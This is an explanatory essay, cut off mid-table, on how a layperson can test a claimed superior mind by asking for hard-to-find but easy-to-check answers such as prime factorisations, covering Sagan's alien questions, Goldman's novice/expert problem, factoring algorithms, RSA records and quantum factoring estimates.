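# Testing a claimed superior reasoner with problems whose answers are easy to check

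## The claim to superior reasoning and the demand for a checkable answer

People sometimes claim to be, or to have contacted, a mind far more powerful than any human one. Someone who hears the claim usually cannot follow the alleged mind's reasoning, but can still test part of the claim by asking for an answer that is hard to produce and easy to check. The usual example is a request for the prime factors of a very large number, which can take enormous work to find but only a single multiplication to confirm. The subject belongs partly to epistemology, where philosophers have long asked how a layperson can tell a real expert from an impostor, and partly to the theory of computation, which studies how much work it takes to solve a problem or check a solution.

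The American astronomer Carl Sagan (1987), in *The Burden of Skepticism*, described an informal version of the test that he ran by post. He occasionally got letters from people who said they were "in contact" with extraterrestrials and invited him to ask the extraterrestrials anything. Because the extraterrestrials were supposedly very advanced, he asked for a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem or of Goldbach's conjecture. Fermat's theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody had proved either when Sagan wrote the essay. He wrote out Fermat's equation with its exponents because extraterrestrials were unlikely to know the theorem by Fermat's name. He never got an answer to these requests, though he always got one to questions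 like "Should we humans be good?"

The essay came out in *Skeptical Inquirer* in the fall of 1987, and *Carl Sagan and the Dangers of Skepticism* (Loxton, 2015) cites the same issue. Sagan may have told the story aloud before that, since the printed text refers to sessions at "our" conference, and one listener, writing on the website No Answers in Genesis, remembered him giving a lecture under the same title in Pasadena that year. Sagan's *The Demon Haunted World*, a book of the mid-1990s, has a lightly rewritten version in which the moral question is "Should we be good?" and an answer "almost always" comes. The more important change is to the purpose of the specific questions, which in 1987 was to find out whether the aliens knew anything and in the book is to find out whether they know anything "beyond what most humans know".

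This is thin evidence about extraterrestrials, because Sagan did not say how many letters he had received and printed none of the replies. The contrast between the two kinds of question is more useful than the tally. Anyone can answer "Should we be good?", and the person who asked cannot check the answer in a way that would distinguish an advanced mind from an ordinary correspondent. A proof either works or has a gap in it, so it can be checked. In a footnote to the later version, Sagan described the questions he wanted as ones whose answers no human knows today but whose correct answers people would recognise immediately. He thought such questions were harder to devise outside mathematics and suggested a contest, "Ten Questions to Ask an Alien". His own examples fit the description only loosely, since even a short proof may need a specialist to check it.

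### Judging a mind one cannot follow

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person can tell a true doctor from a pretender. This is a version of a more general question: how a weaker mind can recognise a stronger one without being able to follow its reasoning. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) treats the passage as an early statement of what Goldman calls the novice/expert problem, which is whether laypeople, while they remain laypeople, can make justified judgments about which putative expert to believe. Goldman was replying in part to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman answers that a layperson can lack those reasons and still have other reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones.

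A claim to superhuman reasoning is harder to check than a claim about a used car. A car buyer can kick the tyres and, as Sagan noted, bring along a friend who understands engines, but nobody has a friend with comparable expertise in superhuman minds.

Personal impressions are a poor substitute for a checkable answer. George Adamski became the first commercially successful "contactee" with his story of meeting blond, white-robed visitors from Venus. Sagan quotes the Air Force officer nominally in charge of UFO investigations, who felt "an immediate urge to believe him" and remembered his honest eyes. But Adamski's story is implausible because the surface of Venus is about 900 degrees Fahrenheit.

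Skill in argument is a somewhat better sign, though how much better is disputed. Goldman allows that if one debater keeps producing rebuttals that the other never answers, a listener who cannot judge the rebuttals may still take this as some indication of superior expertise, but he adds that polish can mislead. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks Goldman concedes too much. He argues that a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert every time unless the expert is also a skilled debater, so the listener learns about rhetorical skill and familiarity with the topic rather than expertise. He also objects more broadly that applying Goldman's criteria properly requires the expertise that the novice lacks.

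A large number of believers does not settle the matter either. Goldman considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a degree of belief when evidence comes in. Under that rule, the strength of evidence depends on how probable it would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. A blind follower agrees with the guru with probability 1 in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own belief. The same holds for someone who echoes the guru 80 per cent of the time, provided the figure is the same whether the guru is right or wrong.

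A statement can help a layperson judge a claimed expert if the layperson will eventually be able to see whether it is true. Goldman's example is the prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 had no means of judging this prediction, so Goldman calls it "esoteric" for them. It becomes "exoteric" on the day itself, when anyone in Santa Fe can look up and check. If someone repeatedly makes predictions of this kind and they keep coming true, novices have grounds for believing that this person has a way of knowing that novices lack, even if they don't understand how it works.

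Sagan made much the same demand of the aliens in UFO literature. Their reported warnings followed the worries of the day, first nuclear war and later AIDS and environmental damage. He asked why none had mentioned CFCs and the ozone layer in the 1950s, or HIV in the 1970s. Either warning would have gone beyond what people knew at the time and been easy to confirm a few decades later.

Predictions about eclipses and epidemics can be checked only after a wait, but a questioner can check the answer to a well-chosen mathematical problem immediately, even without being able to find it. Levy grants in a footnote that judging between competing answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, because the judge can rely on whatever the rival experts agree about. Someone who checks an answer by multiplying two numbers does not need to rely on any expert. Levy's objection therefore does not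 apply to questions of this kind, though there may be few of them. This does not refute Levy, who is writing about disputes such as those over climate and vaccines, where no such easily checked answer is available.

### Who asks, who claims and who answers

Suppose Anna says her grandfather can solve any sudoku. Ben doubts it. He picks a puzzle and gives it to Anna's cousin, who takes it to the grandfather's house and comes back with a completed grid. Ben checks that the original digits are still in place and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once.

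Ben is the *tester*, the person who sets the problem and checks the answer. Anna is the *claimant*, the party who says that a superior reasoner is present. A claimant may also be that reasoner, as the grandfather would be if he made the claim himself. The cousin is a *go-between*, who carries the question to the alleged solver and brings back the answer. The *source* is whatever produced the answer. Anna says it was her grandfather, but it may have been the cousin using a sudoku program on his phone, and Ben's check would give the same result in either case.

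One person can fill several of these roles, and usually did in the cases that interested Sagan. In *The Fine Art of Baloney Detection*, he describes J. Z. Knight, of Washington State, who claimed to be in touch with a 35,000-year-old being named Ramtha. Ramtha spoke English using Knight's tongue, lips and vocal cords, in what sounded to Sagan like an accent from the Indian Raj. Knight was therefore both claimant and go-between. Sagan thought the simplest hypothesis was that she was also the source, since most people can talk and many can put on voices. His correspondents were in the same position, except that they wrote instead of speaking, and so are the subjects in a proposal to question the beings that some people report meeting under the drug DMT.

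### The test in its simplest form

Factoring shows the structure of the test most clearly, and it needs only school arithmetic. A *factor* of a whole number is a whole number that divides it with no remainder. For example, 7 is a factor of 91 because 91 ÷ 7 = 13. A *prime* is a whole number greater than 1 whose only factors are 1 and itself, such as 7 or 13. Any other whole number greater than 1 is *composite*. A *semiprime* is the product of exactly two primes, which may be the same. Both 91 = 7 × 13 and 9 = 3 × 3 are semiprimes, while 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 is composite but not a semiprime.

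The tester asks, "What are the prime factors of 91?" The claimed superior reasoner answers 7 and 13, and the tester multiplies the two numbers to check that the product is 91.

Factorisations are unusually easy to mark because every composite number breaks down into primes in only one way, apart from their order, so there is a single right answer. If the tester knows that the number is a semiprime, one factor is enough. Any factor of 91 other than 1 and 91 must be one of its two primes, and division gives the other. A reply of 3 and 31 fails at once because their product is 93, and neither the claimant's eloquence nor the tester's hopes can change that. Sagan admitted that he found the idea of visitors from other worlds thrilling, and thought that people should be most sceptical where they have an emotional stake in a claim.

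### Four meanings of "superior"

Someone who claims that a mind is superior could mean several things. The mind might go through the same steps as a person in less time, or have better methods and so need fewer steps. It might have more stored knowledge. Or it might reason better across many subjects, which is presumably what most people mean when they call a being very advanced.

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has an extensive fund of true beliefs in some domain and the skills to apply it successfully to new questions, so memorising a great deal is not enough. He counts the ability to use "some external apparatus or data-banks" among those skills. This is reasonable when the aim is to get good advice, but awkward when the aim is to find out whether the expert did the reasoning.

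A correct answer alone shows little about how the solver found it. Someone factoring 8,051 by trying each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) finds a factor, 83, at the twenty-third attempt, and a fast calculator doing the same thing finds it sooner. Someone with a better method might notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7) and so gives the factors 83 and 97 in a single step. Somebody else might look the number up in a table. They all give the same answer, and a tester who checks it by multiplying cannot tell whether the solver was fast, had a better method or looked it up. The answer is also little evidence of reasoning across many subjects, because a program that factors numbers need not be able to do anything else.

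Other questions test for other senses of the word. Sagan wanted to ask Ramtha about the climate, food, languages, weapons and infant mortality of 35,000 years ago, which are questions about stored knowledge. A person of ordinary intelligence who had lived then could answer many of them, while a brilliant mind born last year would have to read what archaeologists have written. Sagan's question about why Alexander the Great never tells channelers where his tomb is also concerns stored knowledge. A correct location would be extraordinary, and an excavation could confirm it, but it would be evidence of access to a fact rather than of Alexander's reasoning ability. Asking for a new proof comes closer to testing reasoning in the broad sense, though the answer is somewhat harder to check.

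Sagan thought that the questions to Ramtha would either teach people something about the period or expose an impostor. But an impostor who had read the archaeology might not slip up, and nobody could confirm on the spot a true statement about something for which archaeologists have no evidence. With factoring, the tester can always confirm a correct answer. Whether factoring is also better at exposing a prepared impostor depends on how the tester chooses the number.

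Even a correct answer leaves several questions open. The problem may not have been hard. A schoolchild can factor 91, so a correct answer to that problem would be no evidence of unusual ability. The tester also may not know who solved the problem, since the tester sees only the answer and, at most, the person who delivered it. The source may already have had the answer, from a table or from the tester's own notes. It is also unclear what else the tester may conclude from a correct answer. Sagan's correspondents were ready to pass on the extraterrestrials' views about how humans ought to live. If one of them had enclosed the factors of some enormous number, Sagan would have had good reason to ask where the factors came from, but it is far from obvious that he would have had any more reason to take the moral advice.

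## Why factors are hard to find and easy to check

A tester who wants evidence of unusual ability needs a much larger number than 91. In *The Principles of Science* (1874), the English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons asked readers which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799. He thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. He wrote that multiplying the two primes had taken him only minutes, but that a good computer (then a person who calculated for a living) would probably need many weeks to find them by trying one prime after another.

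The primes are 89,681 and 96,079. Anyone who knows long multiplication can confirm this with 25 single-digit products and some addition. Someone who tries the primes in order must work through almost 8,700 of them before finding one that divides the number. This gap between the work of finding an answer and the work of checking it is the problem's *verification asymmetry*. A short piece of information that lets a tester confirm an answer quickly is a *certificate*. Either prime is a certificate here, as with 91.

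Jevons overestimated how hard his puzzle was. Other people had found the factors by the early twentieth century, and a reader in 1874 could have found them in perhaps an afternoon by hand. The difference-of-squares method that splits 8,051 in one step also works here, and Pierre de Fermat had described it in the seventeenth century. The reader starts at 92,825, the first whole number whose square is larger than Jevons's number, and moves up by one each time, checking whether the square minus Jevons's number is itself a square. At the fifty-sixth try, 92,880² − 8,616,460,799 = 10,233,601, which is 3,199². The factors are therefore 92,880 − 3,199 and 92,880 + 3,199. Jevons had judged the difficulty by the only method he considered, and a tester today can make the same mistake.

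In October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented a harder case to the American Mathematical Society. He had found that 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, and he published the result in the society's *Bulletin*. According to an often-repeated story, Cole walked to the blackboard without a word, worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1, multiplied the two factors by hand, got the same number and sat down to applause. He reportedly said later that the search took him "three years of Sundays". Anyone can check the factorisation, but the silence, the applause and the remark about Sundays are anecdotes from a 1951 book by Eric Temple Bell, a mathematician and popular writer.

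In 1876, Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite without finding any of its factors. The number 91 shows how this is possible. If p is a prime other than 2, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 cannot be prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Lucas used a different test of the same general kind, and computers can run such tests in moments on numbers with hundreds of digits. A tester can therefore confirm that a number is composite before sending it, and later confirm that the factors in the reply are prime.

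### Certificates and the class NP

Theorists of computation study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the input's length. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of that length. Long multiplication qualifies because doubling the number of digits in both numbers roughly quadruples the work.

The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which every true "yes" has a certificate that someone can check in polynomial time. It doesn't matter who supplies the certificate or how long it takes to find. For example, "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP (for grids of any size) because a completed grid is a certificate that anyone can check in polynomial time.

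The answer to a factoring problem is a number rather than a yes or no, but rewording the problem as "Does N have a factor between 2 and k?" brings it into the class. Any such factor is a certificate for "yes". Asking this question with different values of k is also enough to find a factor. For example, 91 has a factor between 2 and 9, none between 2 and 5, one between 2 and 7 and none between 2 and 6, so its smallest factor is 7. Each question roughly halves the range, so a number of 2,048 binary digits (bits) needs only about a thousand questions.

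A "no" answer also has a certificate. The complete list of prime factors, 7 and 13, proves that 91 has no factor between 2 and 6. Sudoku seems to be different, since nobody knows a short certificate showing that an arbitrary large grid has no solution. Because factoring has short certificates for "no" answers, many theorists doubt that it is "NP-complete", meaning among the hardest problems in NP. If it were, every "no" answer in NP would have a short certificate too, and few theorists expect that.

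Factoring is in NP, which guarantees only that answers can be checked quickly, not that they are hard to find. NP also includes easy questions such as "Is N even?", because it includes every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer in polynomial time. People believe factors are hard to find because of how much computation the methods tried so far require.

### From trial division to the number field sieve

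The simplest method is trial division, which tries dividing N by each prime in turn. The search can stop at the square root of N, since two factors cannot both be larger than that. This works well for small numbers but is useless for a number like RSA-250, a 250-digit semiprime from a set of public challenges named after the RSA encryption system. Its two prime factors have 125 digits each, and there are around 10¹²² smaller primes to try first. A machine that tried a billion billion primes every second would need more than 10⁹⁶ years.

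Fermat's method does better only when the two factors are close together, as Jevons's were. But a solver can use two squares that differ by any multiple of N, not just by N itself, and such pairs are much easier to assemble.

The number N = 1,649 can be factored using the remainders that squares leave when divided by it. The square of 41 is 1,681, which leaves 32, and the square of 43 is 1,849, which leaves 200. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80², so (41 × 43)² leaves the same remainder as 80². Since 41 × 43 = 1,763, which leaves 114, the difference 114² − 80² = (114 − 80)(114 + 80) = 34 × 194 must be a multiple of 1,649. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, which gives 1,649 = 17 × 97.

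The solver can find remainders whose product is a square by breaking them into small primes. A number is a square exactly when each prime appears in it an even number of times. For example, 32 is five 2s multiplied together, and 200 is three 2s and two 5s, so their product has eight 2s and two 5s and is a square. When N is large, the solver first collects an enormous number of remainders that break up completely into small primes, which is the "sieving" stage. The "matrix" stage then solves a huge system of linear equations to find a combination in which every prime appears an even number of times.

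The general number field sieve is the fastest published method of this family for large numbers without special structure. It works in two number systems at once, the ordinary whole numbers and a larger system that includes a root of a carefully chosen polynomial. This keeps the numbers that must break up into small primes much smaller than in the simple version, and smaller numbers break up more often. The usual estimate of its running time is

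exp(1.923 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where exp(x) means e to the power x, and ln N, the natural logarithm of N, is about 2.3 times the number of decimal digits in N. The estimate is heuristic, which means that it relies on plausible but unproven assumptions about how often the numbers in the sieve break up. It also leaves out smaller terms, so it is better for comparing one size with another than for predicting a bill.

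The difficulty of factoring grows exponentially with trial division but more slowly with the number field sieve, so news reports that describe it as growing "exponentially", as they often do, overstate it for the sieve. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits doubles the exponent for trial division, but raises it from about 60 to about 81 for the sieve. The sieve's work still grows far faster than a polynomial, since each extra unit in the exponent multiplies the work by about 2.7.

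### What the records cost

The formula can be compared with real computations. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) reported the factorisation of RSA-240, which has 795 bits, and RSA-250, which has 829. RSA-240 took about 1,000 core-years, a core-year being one processor core running for a year. The announcement quoted in *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) put RSA-250 at roughly 2,700 core-years on the same type of processor, 2,450 for sieving and 250 for the matrix. These figures match the formula's prediction that RSA-250 should take 2.7 times as much work as RSA-240.

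The table below extrapolates from RSA-250 to larger numbers. Only the 2,700 core-years was measured, and the other search figures are calculated from it using the formula. The last column counts the single-digit products in a long multiplication of the two factors.

| Size of N | Decimal digits | Search, relative to RSA-250 | Core-years of 2020 | Digit products to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 250 | 1 | 2,700 | about 16,000 |
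| 862 bits | 260 | 2.6 | 7,000 | about 17,000 |
| 896 bits | 270 | 6.7 | 18,000 | about 18,000 |
| 1,024 bits | 309 | 200 | 540,000 | about 24,000 |
| 2,048 bits | 617 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10¹⁴ | about 95,000 |

The check takes about six times longer in the last row than in the first, and the search takes about two hundred billion times longer. Even the longest check takes an ordinary computer a tiny fraction of a second.

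The figure for 1,024 bits fits an independent estimate of 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years, which the magazine Xakep reported in *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). Estimates for 2,048 bits agree less closely. Cook's *New RSA number factored* uses a standard measure of security to estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number takes roughly 10¹⁰ times the effort of factoring an 862-bit one, while the formula gives about 9 × 10¹⁰. Despite the ninefold difference, either figure puts factoring a 2,048-bit number far out of reach.

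An estimate of how long factoring takes means little without the size of the machine, which a popular comparison leaves out. Infobae's *Rumores de un avance clave de la Inteligencia Artificial en criptografía* (2026), citing *MIT Technology Review*, says that factoring a 617-digit number with current technology would take longer than the age of the universe. On the table's figures, this is true with fewer than about 45,000 cores. With a million cores it would take around 600 million years, which is still hopeless but much less than the age of the universe.

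RSA-250 held the record for more than six years, and then two larger numbers were factored in the same month. Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260, and *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) gives the date as 3 September 2026. Lu posted one 130-digit factor on X with the words "divides RSA-260" and joked that he had used pencil and paper.

That post was a certificate in the strict sense, because anyone with the published challenge number could confirm by division that Lu was right. Cook prints all three numbers in full. The factors end in 581 and 379, and 581 × 379 = 220,199, so their product must end in 199, as RSA-260 does. This check doesn't prove the whole answer, but a mismatch would have refuted it in a minute.

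The post gave no useful details about how Lu had done it. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* presumed that he had sampled primes at random and divided by each. That cannot be right, since there are more than 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits. The same article quotes Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, who expected factoring RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as RSA-250 and thought it "certainly feasible".

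Lu's account appeared on 9 September. According to Root.cz's summary, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, he used the number field sieve, adapting existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The sieving produced 13.85 billion useful relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct, and the matrix had about 656 million rows. The computation used about 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu valued at about $414,000, and the main run took roughly two weeks. He estimated that his software had cut the practical cost of sieving about tenfold compared with the best public methods, without any new mathematics.

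Later in September Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the factors of RSA-896, a 270-digit, 896-bit number. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* reports that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, with up to 2,048 GPUs running at once. Weis also used a GPU version of the open-source software, which the AI model Claude had helped him write, and he stressed that the algorithm itself was not significantly faster. His computation used about 2.2 times as many GPU-days as Lu's, while the formula predicts 2.6. The two men may have used different hardware, so the agreement is only rough.

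These recent figures make 1,024 bits look much less safe than the core-years do. Scaling up Weis's 30 GPU-years gives about 900 GPU-years, or five to six months on 2,048 GPUs, and Lu's bill scales to about $32 million. Both estimates assume that the memory and the matrix stage cause no new problems at that size. For 2,048 bits, Lu's bill grows to about $37,000 trillion, roughly three hundred times the yearly output of the world economy.

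### Is factoring really hard?

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Factoring records show how much computation the known methods need, and mathematicians have looked for better ones for a long time, but no theorem rules out a method that would factor a 2,048-bit number on a laptop. Even a proof that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time solution wouldn't show that factoring is hard, because factoring might not be one of those problems.

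The factoring speeds that mathematicians can prove are much slower than those achieved in practice. For methods that work on every number, use no randomness and rely on no unproven assumption, the best bound cited in *On Factoring and Power Divisor Problems via Rank-3 Lattices* (Gao and Feng, 2025) is David Harvey's. It grows roughly as the fifth root of the number being factored, which is about 10¹²³ steps for a 2,048-bit number. Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance proved a much better bound in 1992 for a method that uses random choices, but it still grows faster than the heuristic estimate for the number field sieve.

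In November 2026 Google published a proof, which it attributes to its AI system Cogentic, that a randomised method achieves the same *type* of growth as the number field sieve with no unproven assumptions. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), Google had not yet released the files that would let others check the formal version of the proof by computer. If the proof holds up, it will advance theory but won't help anyone factor a number in practice, because the constant in the new bound is 105, compared with 1.923 in the sieve's formula. Ignoring smaller terms, the 1992 bound for a 2,048-bit number is about 10⁴⁴ steps, and the new one is about 10¹⁹²¹, far more than trial division needs. The new bound is smaller than the 1992 bound only for numbers with more than about 18 trillion digits.

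The same caution applies to a discovery that would get far more attention, a polynomial-time factoring method for ordinary computers. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* describes a hypothetical one that takes n¹⁰ steps for a number of n bits. For 2,048 bits that is about 1.3 × 10³³ steps, or some 41 million years at a billion billion steps per second. A method that takes n³ steps would be practical.

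Rumours of a fast factoring method spread at the end of November 2026. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote on his blog that he had heard "many, many rumors" that one or both of two AI laboratories had found a way to factor numbers in polynomial time. He later struck the comment out. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* that the paper Anthropic released on 30 November did not concern RSA. Rzeczpospolita found no public evidence that anyone had factored a 2,048-bit key. The rumours are weak evidence that a fast method exists, but a tester can know only what people have published.

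Another difficulty is that the theory describes how the work grows as numbers get longer, while a tester sends one particular number. For any particular number, there is a trivial program that prints its factors at once because they are already written into it. No theorem about growth can therefore prove that a given 617-digit number is hard, so a tester has to rely on how the number was generated.

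Size alone doesn't make a number hard to factor. Half of all whole numbers are even, and about 92 per cent have a prime factor below 1,000. Lenstra's elliptic-curve method can find factors of up to 50 or 60 digits, even in much longer numbers. According to Scientific American, Lu found a factor of a number with more than 25 million digits in 2019, but the factor was much smaller. The 260-digit semiprime was the harder problem because it had no small factor.

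Special structure can also make a large number easy to factor. Fermat's method quickly factors the product of two primes that are too close together, however many digits they have. In 2007, a team factored 2¹⁰³⁹ − 1 with about a tenth of the work that RSA-768 took two years later, even though RSA-768 is 271 bits shorter. The team could use a faster version of the sieve that works for numbers of that form.

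Setting many problems of the same size can make each one easier, since a solver can share some of the work among them. The Russian-language report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) describes a method, found by AI agents at Google DeepMind, that lowers the average work needed to break each further 1,024-bit key about thirtyfold compared with earlier techniques. The usual way to produce a hard number is to multiply two large primes chosen at random, of similar length but not close together, but whoever multiplied the primes knows the answer.

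A tester should also be careful with headlines about "breaking RSA", because breaking RSA and factoring are different tasks. The attack that Xakep describes forges RSA signatures without finding any factors, and it requires temporary access to a device that holds the secret key. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* puts the work for a 1,024-bit key at 2⁶⁵ operations, down from 2⁸⁰. The attack is serious for anyone who relies on such a device, but it does not help anyone factor a number supplied by a tester.

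### Shor's algorithm

The one well-understood way to factor large numbers in polynomial time is an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built a quantum computer that can run it on such numbers.

Most of the algorithm is ordinary arithmetic, as 91 again shows. Dividing successive powers of 2 by 91 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 37, 74, 57, 23, 46, 1, and then the sequence repeats, so its period is 12. The sixth power, halfway through the period, is 64. Its square is the twelfth power, which leaves a remainder of 1, so 64² − 1 is a multiple of 91. This difference of squares, like those in Fermat's method and the sieve, can be factored, here as 63 × 65. 91 shares the factor 7 with 63 and the factor 13 with 65. Some starting numbers don't work as 2 does here, and the solver then tries another.

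For a number with hundreds of digits, the period is so long that no known method on an ordinary computer can find it in a reasonable time. A quantum computer can put a very large number of powers into a single quantum state and make them interfere so that a measurement reveals information about the period. An ordinary computer can then quickly use that information to find the factors, and check them by multiplying them together.

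Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated what a quantum computer would need to factor numbers of this size. For an n-bit number, their design uses about 3n error-free "logical" qubits (quantum bits) and about 0.3n³ resource-intensive basic operations. For 2,048 bits, that is about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.6 billion operations. Real qubits make frequent errors, so a machine must combine many of them into each logical qubit. The paper therefore estimates that the whole computation would take 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours.

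Estimates of how many qubits it would take to factor a 2048-bit RSA integer have been falling for years. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* puts the 2012 estimate at a billion physical qubits. In 2025, Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* cut the 2019 estimate about twentyfold, with a running time of less than a week. Google credits the drop to better algorithms and error correction.

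Two estimates from 2026 go lower still. In February, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster and colleagues, 2026) lowered the estimate to 100,000 physical qubits by using a more efficient family of error-correcting codes. Aaronson writes in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* that he saw a draft and asked the team to change its title, because he expected journalists to think the team had already broken RSA-2048.

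The lowest estimate so far, from the French company Alice & Bob, is 22,593 qubits running for 3.14 days. Its design uses "cat qubits", which strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error. UA.News's *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* explains that the calculation assumes one such error per qubit about every hundred years, whereas the company has reported an average of 44 minutes between them. With one error an hour, the estimate rises to about 45,000 qubits. CHIP's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) notes that no one has peer-reviewed the study and that the company has an obvious interest in its conclusion. CHIP also cautions that the fall from 20 million qubits to 23,000 is not a thousandfold improvement in hardware, because the estimates assume different kinds of machine.

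Quantum computers can't yet factor numbers as large as a tester would use, so Shor's algorithm doesn't currently help anyone who has to answer one. In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) used a machine from 1981, an abacus and a dog to match the existing quantum factoring records.

If a large quantum computer is built, using a longer number will add little protection against factoring. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the work of the number field sieve by about a billion, but it multiplies the main operation count in Gidney and Ekerå's design by only about eight. Checking the factors would take about four times as long. The gap between the work of factoring and the work of checking, which is enormous on ordinary computers, would become fairly modest for anyone with a large quantum computer.

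### What "hard" can mean for a tester

Past estimates of how hard a number is to factor have proved unreliable. In 1977 Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, estimated that a 129-digit challenge number would take 40 quadrillion years to factor. About 600 volunteers with networked computers helped factor it between September 1993 and April 1994. People who choose encryption keys also rely on such estimates. Nadia Heninger, who worked on RSA-250, says in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that regular records are needed to keep recommended key sizes up to date.

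So a tester can defend calling a number "hard" only by specifying that no publicly known method could factor it at a stated cost on a stated date. For example, at the start of December 2026, factoring the product of two random 1,024-bit primes by any published method on existing machines would have cost at least thousands of trillions of dollars. The claim covers only public methods because a government or a company might have a better one and keep it secret.

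The right size of number depends on whom the tester suspects. A 129-digit number would have been plenty against one of Sagan's correspondents, writing from home in 1987. Almost no private individual could factor an 862-bit number even now, but some companies could pay Lu's $414,000 without much trouble, and a laboratory with a large data centre might be able to factor a 1,024-bit number. A deadline makes the problem harder, since even Weis, with up to 2,048 GPUs, needed ten days. But the tester can simply choose 2,048 bits from the start, which only makes the multiplication slightly longer.

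## What a correct answer shows, and about whom

Suppose a tester sends a claimant a 300-digit semiprime, and two 150-digit primes come back. The tester multiplies them and gets the original number. The claimant can then argue as follows:

1. The answer is correct.
2. It was not a lucky guess.
3. Nobody had the answer beforehand.
4. No ordinary means available to the claimant could have produced it in the time allowed.
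5. The claimant did the work, and nobody else.
6. So the claimant has an extraordinary power.

If the first five statements are true, the sixth follows, at least for the ability to factor numbers. But multiplying the factors shows only that the answer is correct, and the tester needs separate reasons to believe everything else. Someone could have known the answer beforehand, for example by memorising or stealing it, but for now it is simplest to assume that nobody did.

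Even correctness is less certain when an answer is as hard to check as it is to find. Thomas Fuller, an enslaved man in eighteenth-century Virginia who could not read or write, was famous for mental arithmetic. The psychologist E. W. Scripture's *Arithmetical Prodigies* (1891) retells how two visitors asked him how many seconds a man aged 70 years, 17 days and 12 hours had lived. After a minute and a half, Fuller said 2,210,500,800. One visitor, working on paper, told him the figure was too high, and Fuller pointed out that the visitor had forgotten the leap years. With 17 leap days added, the two results agreed. The visitor could check the answer only by doing the whole calculation himself, and his own mistake led him to reject a correct answer at first.

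### Lucky guesses

There are roughly n/ln n primes below a large number n, which gives about 2.6 × 10¹⁴⁷ primes with exactly 150 digits. Only two of them are factors of the tester's number. A machine that had made a billion billion guesses every second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 3 × 10¹¹¹ of finding either, so the tester can ignore the possibility of a lucky guess.

A lucky guess is more likely when the number to be factored is small. Rodriguez (2006), in *A Methodology for Studying Various Interpretations of the N,N-dimethyltryptamine-Induced Alternate Reality*, suggests asking the beings that people report meeting under DMT to factor numbers, and gives 23,467 = 31 × 757 as an example. The smaller factor of 23,467 must be below 154. Anyone can rule out 2, 3 and 5 at a glance, which leaves 33 primes and a one in 33 chance of guessing right. Guessing is hardly worthwhile,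 though, because someone who tries the primes in order from 2 reaches 31 at the eleventh division.

A yes-or-no question is an even worse test, because blind guesses about whether a number is prime could be right half the time. The tester would need about twenty such questions to reduce the chance of guessing every answer correctly to one in a million. A single question asking for a large factor makes a lucky answer far less likely than that.

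### Weighing the explanations that are left

Once the tester has ruled out luck, they have to compare the other explanations that would each produce the right answer. The *likelihood ratio*, which Goldman used to assess the guru's followers, works for any two explanations. Multiplying the odds of one explanation against the other before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose that before the test, the tester thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the claimant is a superior being, and a one in 100,000 chance of hidden help, meaning that somebody with enough computing power secretly supplies the answer. Otherwise the claimant is an ordinary person working alone. These figures are invented, but it is reasonable to rank hidden help as more likely, since people have often arranged secret help and nobody has yet confirmed a superior being. Assume also that the answer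 would certainly be right if it came from a superior being or hidden help.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a right answer | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
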